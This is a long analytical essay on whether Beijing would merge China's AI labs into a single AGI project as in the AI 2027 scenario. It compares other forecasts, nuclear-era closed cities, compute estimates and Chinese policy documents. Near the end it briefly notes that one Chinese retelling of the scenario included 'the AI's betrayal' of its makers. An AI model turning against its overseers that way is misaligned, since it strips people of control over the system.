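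So China has a policy that could produce a multi-gigawatt AI site, but the site would be about a thousand kilometres west of Tianwan. This is stronger evidence against the location than against the guarded zone, since the state could put the same fences and airgap around a cluster in Inner Mongolia. A nuclear plant offers steadier power than wind and solar, but Inner Mongolia also has a great deal of coal.

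### Closed cities of the nuclear programmes

China and the United States have both put their best scientists in guarded sites before. The American government chose Los Alamos, New Mexico, as its bomb laboratory in November 1942. Scientists began arriving the next spring, and the first test followed in July 1945. Oak Ridge, the uranium enrichment site in Tennessee, is more like the CDZ in that the government chose it partly for the plentiful electricity from nearby dams. It grew from farmland to about 75,000 people in under three years.

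China's equivalent took longer. Work on the weapons base in Qinghai, known as Factory 221, began in 1958, but the withdrawal of Soviet help and the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward slowed it. Most of the weapons scientists moved there from Beijing only in 1963, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The American case shows that a state can move researchers within months in wartime. The six years between the start of work on Factory 221 and the first test are perhaps a better guide for a remote site in a poor country, but China builds far faster today.

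Isolation made it harder for Los Alamos to recruit. The physicist Isidor Rabi, for example, declined to move there and came only as a consultant. The scenario suggests that losing people matters less as AI improves. When Washington demands security clearances at OpenBrain in May 2027, some foreigners and people with suspect views lose their places, but this is "only somewhat costly" because AI already does so much of the work. The Chinese researchers start to gather a year earlier, when their models are weaker and each person matters more. If the best of them resent leaving Beijing or Hangzhou for a compound, progress in the zone could slow when it depends most on them.

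Compartments also slow research. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wanted each group to know only what its own task required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded him to let scientists talk freely inside the fence, because one group often had the solution to another's problem. This probably brought the bomb sooner, but it probably also hastened the leak of the plutonium bomb's design, which Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both passed to the Soviet Union while working there. The CDZ has both a fence and compartments, which protects it better against people like Fuchs but gives up some of the free exchange that is a main reason for merging laboratories.

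Tianwan would also be an odd choice for a closed city. Six of its eight reactors are Russian designs. Vesti's *Специалисты АЭС "Тяньвань" сообщили, как готовились к пуску седьмого энергоблока* describes specialists from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, loading fuel into unit 7 alongside Chinese colleagues in August 2026, just after the fictional zone opens next door. China could fence the data centre off from the reactors, but its security service would still have to deal with foreign engineers coming and going while unit 8 is under construction.

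### Spies or missiles

Putting the chips in one place makes them easier to guard but also easier to destroy. In the scenario, 60% of China's compute is at Tianwan by August 2027, and the Pentagon is planning strikes on Chinese data centres. One successful attack could destroy more than half of China's AI capacity. If the same chips were split equally among ten sites, the loss of one site would eliminate only 6% of China's compute. China also couldn't keep the location secret, because any commercial imaging satellite can see a 4 GW data centre and its cooling equipment. Tianwan is on the coast, so it is easier to reach from ships and submarines than a site in Ningxia would be.

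The reactors complicate an American attack on the data centre, because a missile that misses could hit one. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, and on military targets near them, where the release of radiation could kill many civilians. However, the United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and there is an exception for plants whose electricity directly supports military operations. An attacker could also target the data centre's transformers and cooling equipment instead of the reactors. The reactors would probably make Washington hesitate, but China would be taking a large risk if it relied on that.

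In the scenario China concentrates its AI work at one site, but when it last feared such strikes, it dispersed its defence industries. From 1964, under a programme called the Third Front, it moved them inland and scattered them among mountains, at great expense and with poor efficiency. Around 1970 the nuclear weapons designers moved from Qinghai to Sichuan as part of the same effort. Dispersal would be easier for AI than it was for heavy industry, since OpenBrain already trains on campuses spread across a continent. But those campuses depend on fibre links that spies might tap and that OpenBrain has to keep open. A single airgapped site is the better choice if China expects theft and cyberattacks, the threats it faces in the first half of 2027. Once the United States is seriously considering missile strikes, several smaller sites in western China would be safer, even with the links between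 them.

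## What other late-2020s scenarios assume about China

The single Chinese laboratory is almost unique to *AI 2027*. China is also America's only serious rival in AI in other scenarios, but in most of them either several Chinese companies keep competing or the state pushes hard on AI without merging companies. The clearest exception is a short story that takes its fictional companies and most of its technical assumptions from *AI 2027*.

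### A government that "wakes up"

The idea that Beijing will suddenly take AGI seriously is older than AI 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the race to superintelligence, in June 2024. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he expects the Communist Party to make an extraordinary effort once it "wakes up to AGI". He thinks ordinary news will prompt this, such as AI doing the work of software engineers, companies worth $10 trillion and plans for trillion-dollar computing clusters.

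China then has to outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms. Aschenbrenner thinks it can outbuild the United States with chips that Chinese factories already make. He estimates that Huawei's 910B gave a half to a third as much performance per dollar as an Nvidia chip. He thinks this gap is manageable, because manufacturing accounts for less than 20% of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and chips account for 50–60% of the cost of a data centre. If manufacturing cost three times as much, the chip's price would rise by at most 40% and the data centre's cost by at most 20–24%. He expects electricity to be a tighter limit than chips, and China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

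As part of this argument, Aschenbrenner noted with some surprise that China could still buy Western high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, but the US government restricted those sales in December 2024.

Aschenbrenner thinks theft would be easy. He says America's lead in algorithms might soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but someone could explain the essential recipe in an hour's phone call. He argues that Chinese engineers lack only the recipe, because they already train large models and so have the unwritten practical know-how that some people say a thief would also need. China could also steal the weights of an automated AI researcher.

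Aschenbrenner's account already contains most of AI 2027's China story, except for the merger of Chinese AI labs. He compares China to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later. Google merged its two AI labs, Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, but he draws no conclusions from that merger.

He does forecast an American merger. According to a reader's notes on the series, *AGI as National Security*, he expects a government-led project by 2027–28, which American laboratories join more or less voluntarily, on terms like those between the Pentagon and Boeing or Lockheed. In AI 2027, the American companies merge only in the slowdown ending, more than a year after the Chinese companies start merging.

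*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise by RAND, an American research institute that often works for the government. Participants playing senior American officials learn from their intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a crash programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support.

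At the $40,000 per H100e that OpenBrain pays in AI 2027, $200 billion would buy 5 million H100e, the number the CDZ holds in August 2027. China couldn't buy that many within a year under export controls, so such a programme would run short of chips before money. This may be why Predd and colleagues found participants unsure whether to believe the 12-month target. Participants who most feared falling behind wanted to hinder China or speed up American work, while those who most feared the technology itself were more willing to seek an understanding with Beijing. The crisis depends on a decision and a budget from Beijing, and would be much the same if several laboratories shared the money.

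### Pooling after a war over Taiwan

China does pool its resources in *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, a story posted on the forum LessWrong within days of AI 2027, but for a different reason. A trade war has slowed OpenBrain, but China, whose chips are mostly old or smuggled, still can't keep up. In late 2026 it invades Taiwan, a year or two earlier than it had planned, and the United States stays out. Engineers at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, destroy their own plant, which will take more than four years to replace.

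Beijing then pools its resources for an all-out attempt to overtake the United States, while Washington caps the share of chips that OpenBrain may use for itself. By early 2027, DeepCent has a model, A1, that is somewhat better than the company's best human researcher. Training it took most of DeepCent's servers for over 90 days. China also steals almost every important American advance, and for a while it has an edge.

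The edge matters little because A1 only triples the speed of research. Its copies think too much alike, so thousands of them are about as useful as ten extremely fast colleagues. In AI 2027, the same multiplier comes early in the takeoff because new chips keep arriving. With no new chips in the Taiwan story, progress is very slow by the end of 2027. China gives up on A1 as a secret military project and releases it to businesses.

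*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* presents its story as semi-plausible and not the most likely path, so it can't count as a second, independent forecast of a Chinese merger. But it suggests that a chip shortage could cause one. If China couldn't get more chips by any route, pooling its existing ones would be the only way left to attempt a larger training run, though this would work only once. A commenter on the story expected that if AI agents stay unreliable, Chinese companies would have between a tenth and a hundredth of the American training compute, mostly because AI would never become a priority.

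### Several companies, short of chips

More often, the scenarios leave China's companies as they are. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios that start in mid-2025, and in three of them Beijing holds back, for different reasons. In "Plateau", AI stops improving quickly, and the US and Chinese governments come to doubt that it will decide wars. In "Big AI", export controls slow the Chinese companies' experiments and keep them from serving all their customers. Beijing invests heavily but avoids an arms race, because AI agents are economically valuable but not militarily decisive. By early 2027 the Chinese companies are more than a year behind.

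"Diplomacy" is the most relevant of the three because AI speeds up its own development in it, yet China still has no single project. Both governments see AI's military value, but their defence ministries don't know what the companies have built internally, and bureaucracy hinders a streamlined programme. AI 2027's General Secretary faces no such obstacle in 2026. CFG's version seems at least as believable for a year when the most capable systems are still inside companies.

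Anthropic published the essay *2028* in May 2026 to argue for tighter export controls. It also depicts several Chinese laboratories. Anthropic describes them as under the Party's "jurisdiction and control", meaning that the Party could give them orders, but the Party does not use that power to merge them in either of the essay's two outcomes for 2028.

In the first outcome, Washington has acted against chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and "distillation attacks". In these attacks, a company trains a model on a stronger model's answers without permission, typically through thousands of fraudulent accounts. American models are then 12–24 months ahead and their lead is growing. China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, and Chinese companies sell mainly to a small group of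 autocracies.

In Anthropic's second outcome, Washington has left these routes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China may even gain more from AI than the United States does, because it adopts it faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres around the world, using older chips that China can spare because it meets its own needs with American ones. Anthropic therefore concludes that China could be slightly behind in model quality without losing the competition.

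The outcomes differ mostly because of compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. It cites another that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Merging China's laboratories wouldn't change either figure, so if Anthropic is right about what holds China back, one Chinese laboratory would be nearly as constrained as several.

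The 12–24 month figure is a judgement, and Anthropic says only that such a lead "may be possible". It puts the current American lead at several months or more. For the lead to reach two years, the controls would have to stop, within about 18 months, routes that Chinese companies have used for years. In January 2026 the House passed a bill against remote access to restricted chips by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had still not passed it when the essay appeared.

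### Who gains from the argument

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. It sells the kind of model that Chinese companies imitate and undercut, and it asks the government to help stop the copying and to promote American AI abroad. It also buys enormous numbers of chips, and American customers can buy the chips that Nvidia can't sell to China. This interest is a reason for some caution about the argument's estimate of how much the controls could achieve, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

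Nvidia has the opposite interest, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known critic of the controls. In May 2025 he called them a failure. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about half in four years, and he said the controls had given Chinese chip companies the motivation and state support to develop faster. Anthropic's essay responds, without naming him, that Beijing had launched its main chip programmes years before the controls, and that Chinese laboratories and chipmakers were still short of what they needed.

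These positions are more compatible than they sound because they concern different periods. A guaranteed home market could make Huawei a stronger competitor in the 2030s, while the shortage could hold Chinese labs back in 2028. The short-term effect matters more if AGI arrives around 2028, as Anthropic expects, but Huang's objection becomes much stronger if AGI takes another decade.

A second objection is that scarcity makes engineers inventive. Fortune (2026) credits DeepSeek's success to narrow targets, lean training and energy efficiency, and repeats its parent company's claim to have trained a model for only $6 million. Anthropic replies that finding efficient methods itself takes a great deal of compute, because researchers have to run many experiments. By DeepSeek's own accounting, the $6 million covered only the final training run, not the earlier research. The figure is therefore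 evidence that a Chinese laboratory can train a good model cheaply once it knows how, but it doesn't show how much it cost to develop the methods.

### Robots, leverage and a treaty

*Europe 2031* assumes that China dominates physical AI, meaning robots and other machines, while the United States leads in cognitive AI, as Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* reports. Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues published the scenario in June 2026 and describe it as disciplined imagination, not a prediction. In it, both countries use their position to put pressure on Europe. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, describes the climax, in which the United States threatens to cut off Europe's computing power unless it gets control of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and the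 EU gives in. The plot requires China to have factories and bargaining power, and it could have both without a national AGI laboratory.

The compute appendix to *Europe 2031* puts China's share of world AI compute at about 11%, rising to about 15% by 2031, with a little under 70% for the United States. The 11% is a share of electrical power. In H100e, the unit AI 2027 uses, China has only about 5%, because its chips need roughly twice as much power as the world average for the same work. That is less than half the 12% in AI 2027. Some of the difference may come from counting chips by owner, since Chinese companies also rent them abroad.

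The AI Futures Project itself moved away from the single laboratory in its second large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction" in its announcement, but China's part is closer to a forecast. The American government makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country has to behave believably, as Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

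China is losing the race and agrees to a joint system of regulation, partly because it prefers an enforced tie to defeat. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into licensed data centres that each side can inspect. In the early 2030s, Alibaba and DeepSeek are still separate companies and train models under a shared capability limit. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's description of "multiple companies across multiple countries" developing AI slowly instead of racing in secret.

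This isn't a retraction, because a deal removes the main reason for a merger. But it shows that the state could decide where nearly every chip goes and leave the companies separate. The closest thing to the CDZ in Plan A is a secret project that China might run on chips the inspectors miss. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. Based on AI 2027's figures for August 2027, the other 1.5% would be about 125,000 H100e in China. Alexander reports that a secret project of this kind would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

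Aschenbrenner had dismissed a treaty of this kind as fanciful, because a country that broke it could gain a decisive lead within months. The disagreement is largely about how many chips inspectors would miss. If they miss only 1.5%, a country that cheats makes slow progress and the other side has years to respond. If they miss a large share, or if better algorithms make a small share sufficient, his objection holds.

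Another RAND study, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), reverses AI 2027's view of who benefits from centralisation. Its eight scenarios differ partly in how centralised AGI development is. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, above all China, whereas in AI 2027 centralisation is China's only advantage by August 2027. These views can both be true, since RAND's concerns AGI spreading across the world and AI 2027's concerns centralising chips within one country. But a China that gains from the spread of AI has less reason to isolate its best researchers in a compound.

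### The scenarios compared

A dash means that there is no date or figure to compare.

| Scenario | Projects in China, and who directs them | When they form | China's compute | Source of frontier models | How far behind | Does the plot need a merger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | One, around DeepCent, under the General Secretary | Mid-2026 to mid-2027 | 12% of the world's, later 10% | Own training, then stolen weights | About six months, less after the theft | Partly: it needs a close rival |
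| Situational Awareness | A national push led by the Party | When the Party "wakes up" | – | Own training, stolen algorithms or weights | Two months or two years, depending on American security | No |
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | Pooled national effort, with DeepCent in front | Late 2026, after the invasion | – | Own training, stolen advances | Briefly ahead | No: the chip shortage stalls everyone |
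| Two Moonshots (Predd and colleagues) | A $200 billion Party programme | At the start of the exercise | – | Own programme | – | No, only a state programme |
| Big AI (CFG) | Several companies, with state investment | No merger | Limited by export controls | Own training | Over a year by early 2027 | No |
| Diplomacy (CFG) | Several companies, later under a US–China deal | No merger; deal in 2029 | – | Own training | Close enough to pass a paused America | No |
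| American lead (Anthropic) | Several companies under Party jurisdiction | No merger | About one-eleventh of America's | Own training, with less copying | 12–24 months | No |
| Near parity (Anthropic) | Several companies under Party jurisdiction | No merger | Topped up by smuggling, imports and foreign data centres | Own training, distillation | A few months | No |
| Europe 2031 (Juijn and colleagues) | – | – | 11% by power, 5% in H100e; 15% by power in 2031 | – | Behind in cognitive AI, ahead in physical AI | No |
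| Plan A (Astral Codex Ten) | Alibaba, DeepSeek and others, under joint regulation | Deal in the late 2020s | – | Own training in inspected data centres | Behind, then held level | No |

The scenarios differ most on the gap between China and the United States, which ranges from a short Chinese lead in the Taiwan story to a two-year Chinese lag in Anthropic's first outcome. How China organises its laboratories explains little of this difference. In both of Anthropic's outcomes, the same Chinese companies operate under the same Party, yet the lag differs by at least several months and perhaps by almost two years because of what the US government does about chips and copying. The two American leads Aschenbrenner describes likewise depend on how well American companies guard their secrets. Even in AI 2027, China closes the gap faster by stealing Agent-2 than by merging its laboratories.

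Nearly all the scenarios assume that China is the only country that could catch up with the United States, and nearly all assume that it is short of advanced chips. Most also assume that it depends on American technology that it buys, copies or steals. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors have read one another and mostly write to influence American or European governments. They work out in detail what Washington or Brussels should do, but give much less attention to why Beijing would prefer one laboratory to several.

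## Would Beijing choose a single AGI project? The case on each side

Most of the published debate about China and AGI is about whether the leadership wants AGI. Few specialists directly discuss whether it would merge the country's AI companies to get there. These are separate questions, because a government can want AGI and still leave several companies to compete for it, as the American government does.

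### The case for one project

People who expect a merger point first to the shortage of chips. Each Chinese company may have too few to match the leading American labs on its own, and pooling them would allow a larger training run than any one company could manage.

Beijing already accepts part of this argument. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) continues a National Unified Computing Power Network that sends computing jobs to data centres with spare capacity. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) collects specialists' comments on the plan, including those of Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China. She thinks export controls have pushed planners to get more work out of the chips they have, because the state can do little more to speed up chipmaking but can cut waste directly. The plan also tries to stop local governments building unneeded data centres and to move organisations from their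 own servers to big cloud companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

This kind of pooling doesn't require a merger and may make one less necessary. The network serves many users at many sites, whereas DeepCent needs most of the chips for itself, preferably in one place. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the same collection that the plan also explores "ultra-large" computing clusters. Those could be used to train a frontier model, but the state could rent them to several companies in turn.

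Fear of losing an AI race could push Beijing further toward a single project. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the newsletter ChinaTalk links American talk of racing China to the belief that whoever automates AI research first will win, and adds that China doesn't seem close to doing so. A Chinese leader who came to share that belief would weigh the disruption of a merger against permanent inferiority. He might go ahead even if he disliked software companies, and his distrust of them might even make a merger more attractive, since the merger would put party officials inside the project.

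The party also has more power over companies than Washington does. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in the DigiChina collection that China's hierarchical system can align laws, permits and local trials quickly once it decides that an industry is strategic. Her example is driverless taxis, which operate in more than 20 Chinese cities but only six American ones. OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가*, a Korean commentary from September 2026, says that American companies have to agree among themselves to slow down, while the Chinese state can slow development without asking companies.

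The commentary's own example, China's new AI safety framework, is milder than that. The framework has no legal force, although regulators refer to it when they review AI services. Baidu's chatbot is better evidence, because the company demonstrated it in March 2023 and then waited months for the internet regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence. But delaying a product is much easier than getting rival research teams to work well together. The party could make Alibaba hand over its chips in a few weeks and still have trouble getting good research from the staff transferred with them.

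In February 2026, Chinese leader Xi Jinping told an audience at a technology park outside Beijing that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. The Greek news site Enikos relays this from the *New York Times*, along with the newspaper's view that the leadership puts practical applications ahead of AGI. The park houses hundreds of companies, and the city gives AI developers free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, so the park isn't much like the CDZ.

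### The evidence that Beijing already wants AGI

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, thinks Beijing has already decided to pursue AGI. His *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) traces the goal from a research topic in a 2017 plan to national policy in 2025. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI research. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with government support, and Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai later started their own AGI programmes. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1 model appeared, Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI.

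Johnson argues that the party wants both to pursue AGI and to spread AI through the economy, goals usually treated as alternatives. In his view, applications bring growth and political support, while frontier models give China a technology that foreigners can't withhold. This answers the common objection that Beijing talks mostly about AI in factories and hospitals.

It isn't a forecast of a merger, though. In Johnson's account, the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. He expects more detailed targets and new national programmes. In a note, he quotes the report of Xi's April 2025 meeting as calling for an innovation system "led by enterprises", which is hard to reconcile with taking researchers away from those enterprises.

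Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied the state's own AGI research. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* concludes from scientific papers that China pursues broadly capable AI as state policy, and that its researchers have a mandate to gain a "first mover advantage". *Wuhan’s AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects in that city. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation is working with Huawei on a general AI platform for local industry. A Peking University institute is building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people meant to help officials govern and help the AI learn. The simulator's researchers believe that AI becomes general by having built-in values and acting in an environment, rather than by training on ever more text.

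Chinese state bodies fund work that they call AGI, but they fund more than one method. Hannas and colleagues identify the Wuhan institutes with the country's two largest state-funded AGI research groups, which use different methods in the same development zone. China also funds approaches based on brain science. If officials are unsure which method will work, they have a good reason to keep several teams, because a merged laboratory would probably give most of its chips to one method.

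The projects are also small by the standards of *AI 2027*. Wuhan's AI computing centre had 400 petaflops of capacity in September 2024, and Hannas and colleagues cite a projection of 30 exaflops for the whole city in 2025. An H100 provides about one petaflop in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. If the Wuhan figures use the same arithmetic, the centre would have about 400 H100e and the city about 30,000, which is 2% of the 1.5 million that *AI 2027* gives China in mid-2025.

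### The case against

Sceptics point to the goals Chinese policy sets for officials. The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 call for over 70% uptake of new AI devices and agents by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati treats these numbers as signals to officials and companies about where to put their effort, not as binding targets. They are therefore useful evidence of priorities, though poor forecasts of uptake.

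Officials seem to have understood the signal. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), issued on 31 July, repeats the 90% goal for 2030 and adds a target of 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industry. A week later, China Electronics News (2026) argued that countries were now competing on their whole industrial ecosystems, not just on technical performance. In early December the industry ministry held a conference on AI Plus. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that China had more than 6,600 AI companies by then, and that over 30% of large industrial enterprises used AI. The ministry also promised work on advanced chips, basic algorithms and brain-inspired AI, so it hasn't given up on research.

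The five-year plan also gives companies more freedom. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, explains in the DigiChina collection that too many Chinese discoveries happen in state universities and institutes with weak links to business. The plan therefore has a chapter on the central role of companies in innovation. It offers leading companies "greater autonomy" over technical methods, partners and spending in state-funded projects. A merger would take away these choices and could recreate the problem the chapter is meant to solve. Murphy cautions that the plan is vague about how this will happen.

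Leaders may also not expect a sudden takeoff. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, from early 2025, presents a debate between someone who believes China is racing to AGI and a sceptic, and mostly sides with the sceptic. It finds no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of science policy, had said that China would not "blindly follow trends". When Xi met business leaders that winter, the best seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) likewise describes China's strategy as built around long-term development. The Wire China has also published the argument that American companies are racing one another and use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

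Part of the ChinaTalk case is out of date. It relied on how little money Chinese AI companies could raise, and cited a Forbes estimate that DeepSeek was worth between $1 billion and $10 billion. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports a DeepSeek funding round of at least $12 billion, more than the top of that range for the whole company. Investors have clearly changed their minds, but that is little evidence of what the Politburo would choose. Tencent, a competitor, backed the round without any state merger.

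Competition has also worked well for the state. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute points out in the DigiChina collection that the government's annual report credits Chinese models with leading the development of open-source AI worldwide. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and was founded in 2023, so a merger of China's AI laboratories in 2022 would have missed it. New competitors keep arriving, and Osawa reports in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry have started building their own models. Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, calls the Chinese approach "managed pluralism", which seems a fair name for a system with this many companies and this much state guidance.

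The last objection is that outsiders would notice a merger and respond with tighter controls. Alibaba, Tencent and several smaller AI developers have shareholders who would want to know why their chips and researchers had gone. Washington has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to vetted Chinese customers, and it could end those sales if it learned of a national AGI project. I'd give this objection the least weight if Beijing were already committed. Arcesati thinks Beijing cares more about making its own chips than about buying American ones, so the threat matters less as Huawei's chips improve. The first stage of the merger in *AI 2027* would also be hard to detect.

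The sceptics describe present policy better than their opponents do. But the General Secretary in *AI 2027* also prefers manufacturing until he changes his mind, so documents that favour manufacturing are evidence against the scenario's date for the merger more than against the possibility of one. They can't show what the same people would do if something alarmed them. METR's November 2026 findings on AI-driven research at Anthropic are the kind of news that might alarm them, and all the plans described here came out before those findings.

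### What Chinese documents mean by "AGI"

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能, literally "general artificial intelligence". In an interview with Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, Hannas and Chang trace it to the researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it as the equivalent of the English "AGI". They have read thousands of Chinese documents on AI and find that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

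A translator at CSET, their own institution, disagrees. In a note to one translation, the translator uses "general purpose AI" on the grounds that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that thinks like a human. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* accepts either meaning, depending on context.

The context sometimes suggests which meaning is intended. The Politburo first used the term in spring 2023. A couple of months later, an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, explained it by contrast with specialised AI and called the technology "early stage", which favours the modest meaning. In February 2025, however, Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the same newspaper that the world was moving from weak to strong AI. Companies use the term even more loosely. Qian's *Inside China's Giant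 AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype. Qian advises people who ask whether China takes AGI seriously to decide first what they mean by "AGI" and by "China".

Even the ambitious translation doesn't imply that Beijing would merge its AI labs. A government can believe in human-level AI without believing that it will arrive by 2028 or that whoever has it first will win. The commitments a government makes in a document are therefore more informative than which English word fits best.

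| Document | What it has on general AI | What it commits |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | Mathematical models and theory, in passing | A research topic |
| Politburo meeting, spring 2023 | A call to develop it and build an "innovation ecosystem" | A slogan for others to interpret |
| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | "Exploring new paths" to it | Local research support and shared cloud computing |
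| Industry ministry funding round | A place on a list with the metaverse and humanoid robots | Projects with data centres of 1,024 GPUs |
| Natural science foundation guide, 2025 | Several research approaches | Research grants |
| Xi's Politburo session, April 2025 | No use of the term | A general instruction to lead in AI |
| AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | No direct use of the term | Uptake goals for 2027 and 2030 |
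| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | An instruction to "explore" its development | No specific project |

Johnson reads Xi's 2025 session as tacit support for AGI, and the emphasis on agents in AI Plus as a benchmark for "applied AGI". Kyle Chan, who writes the newsletter High Capacity, points out that neither text mentions AGI, and his reading is closer to their wording. Johnson could still be right that agents and large models lead to AGI whatever officials call them, but the texts would then show only that the leadership supports the technology, without showing what it expects from it.

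The five-year plan is the hardest evidence to interpret. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter argues that these plans affect the promotion of provincial leaders and so direct real resources. The discussion also notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Both points are fair. The headline goals in Chongqing's own plan copy the national plan's uptake rate but leave out AGI, which suggests that local leaders paid more attention to the uptake rate.

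The funding that exists is spread thinly. ChinaTalk's sceptic describes an earlier $300 million AI "megaproject" that ended up paying for dozens of small research projects. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised AI companies one trillion yuan over five years, about $28 billion a year, but the money is for everything from chips to robots and new materials. The documents show real intent among some research bodies and cities, modest funding, and a slogan from the top leadership. None contains a request that companies pool their models or staff.

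### The bomb, the chip funds and the train makers

Chinese officials often invoke "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite between 1964 and 1970. ChinaTalk observes that Xi refers to this kind of mobilisation in the abstract but hasn't applied it to AGI. The programme was several projects, with one ministry running the nuclear work, a separate missile organisation building the rockets, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences starting the satellite. From 1962 a committee under Premier Zhou Enlai gave the nuclear project priority and settled disputes among its many suppliers.

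Within the nuclear project, however, the part most like DeepCent was the single institute that designed the weapons. But that institute had no private competitors to absorb, and its designers knew a bomb was possible because other countries had built one. China's leaders don't have that assurance about AGI. If an American company clearly succeeded, they would have it and the comparison might become closer, but by then it would be too late to start from scratch.

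The state chip funds, known as the "Big Fund", began in 2014 and are now in their third round, worth about $47 billion. They buy stakes in many companies, including direct competitors such as the chip manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong. Beijing wanted chips as badly as it is ever likely to want AI models, yet it did not merge these companies into a single project. The results were mixed, and in 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several of the fund's managers, so a future leader might see the funds as a reason to try something more centralised.

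Beijing does merge companies that it owns. The best example of competitors becoming one company is the merger of the country's two big train makers, which had been undercutting each other for foreign contracts. They announced the merger in December 2014 and were trading as one company, CRRC, by the following June. But they had the same state owner and made a mature product. The state had created them in 2000 by splitting a single company, partly to increase competition. It similarly split the shipbuilding industry in 1999 and recombined the two halves in 2019.

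DeepSeek and Alibaba are private, and their products change every few months. The state took control of nearly all private industry in 1956, so it has the means to take them over, but that campaign aimed to change ownership rather than to invent anything. I don't know of a case in which Beijing merged competing private research companies in a fast-moving field. The bomb programme makes it easier to imagine a committee that allocates chips and tells the companies to cooperate. That would be an important change but would fall short of the merger in *AI 2027*.

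### How Chinese media covered AI 2027

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a small study of Chinese reactions to *AI 2027*, treats censorship as a clue to official thinking. It examines nine items, mostly from the first few days after *AI 2027* came out in April 2025: a news article, a forum discussion, two videos and five posts on blogs or social media. Many of them left out DeepCent, Chinese espionage or the race with the United States.

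The news article appeared on two large platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, with a timeline that omitted every reference to China. A blog post on Tencent News removed the rivalry but kept "China fully awakens" in mid-2026, and the blogger joked that China had woken up ahead of schedule. By my count from the study's descriptions, four of the nine left out the race, one mentioned it briefly and four discussed it. Of the four that discussed it, one was presented as science fiction and had 24 views. Another called China "East Big" and included the merger, the theft and the AI's betrayal.

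We can infer very little about Beijing from this. The study's explanation is that writers probably censored themselves to avoid trouble, which they could have done without instructions from above or an official opinion about AGI. Most items reached few people, although the forum discussion had about 155,000 views and included plenty of open argument about the scenario's treatment of China. The *AI 2027* website remained available in China. Censors care most about material that might lead to protests, so they may have ignored a long forecast in English.

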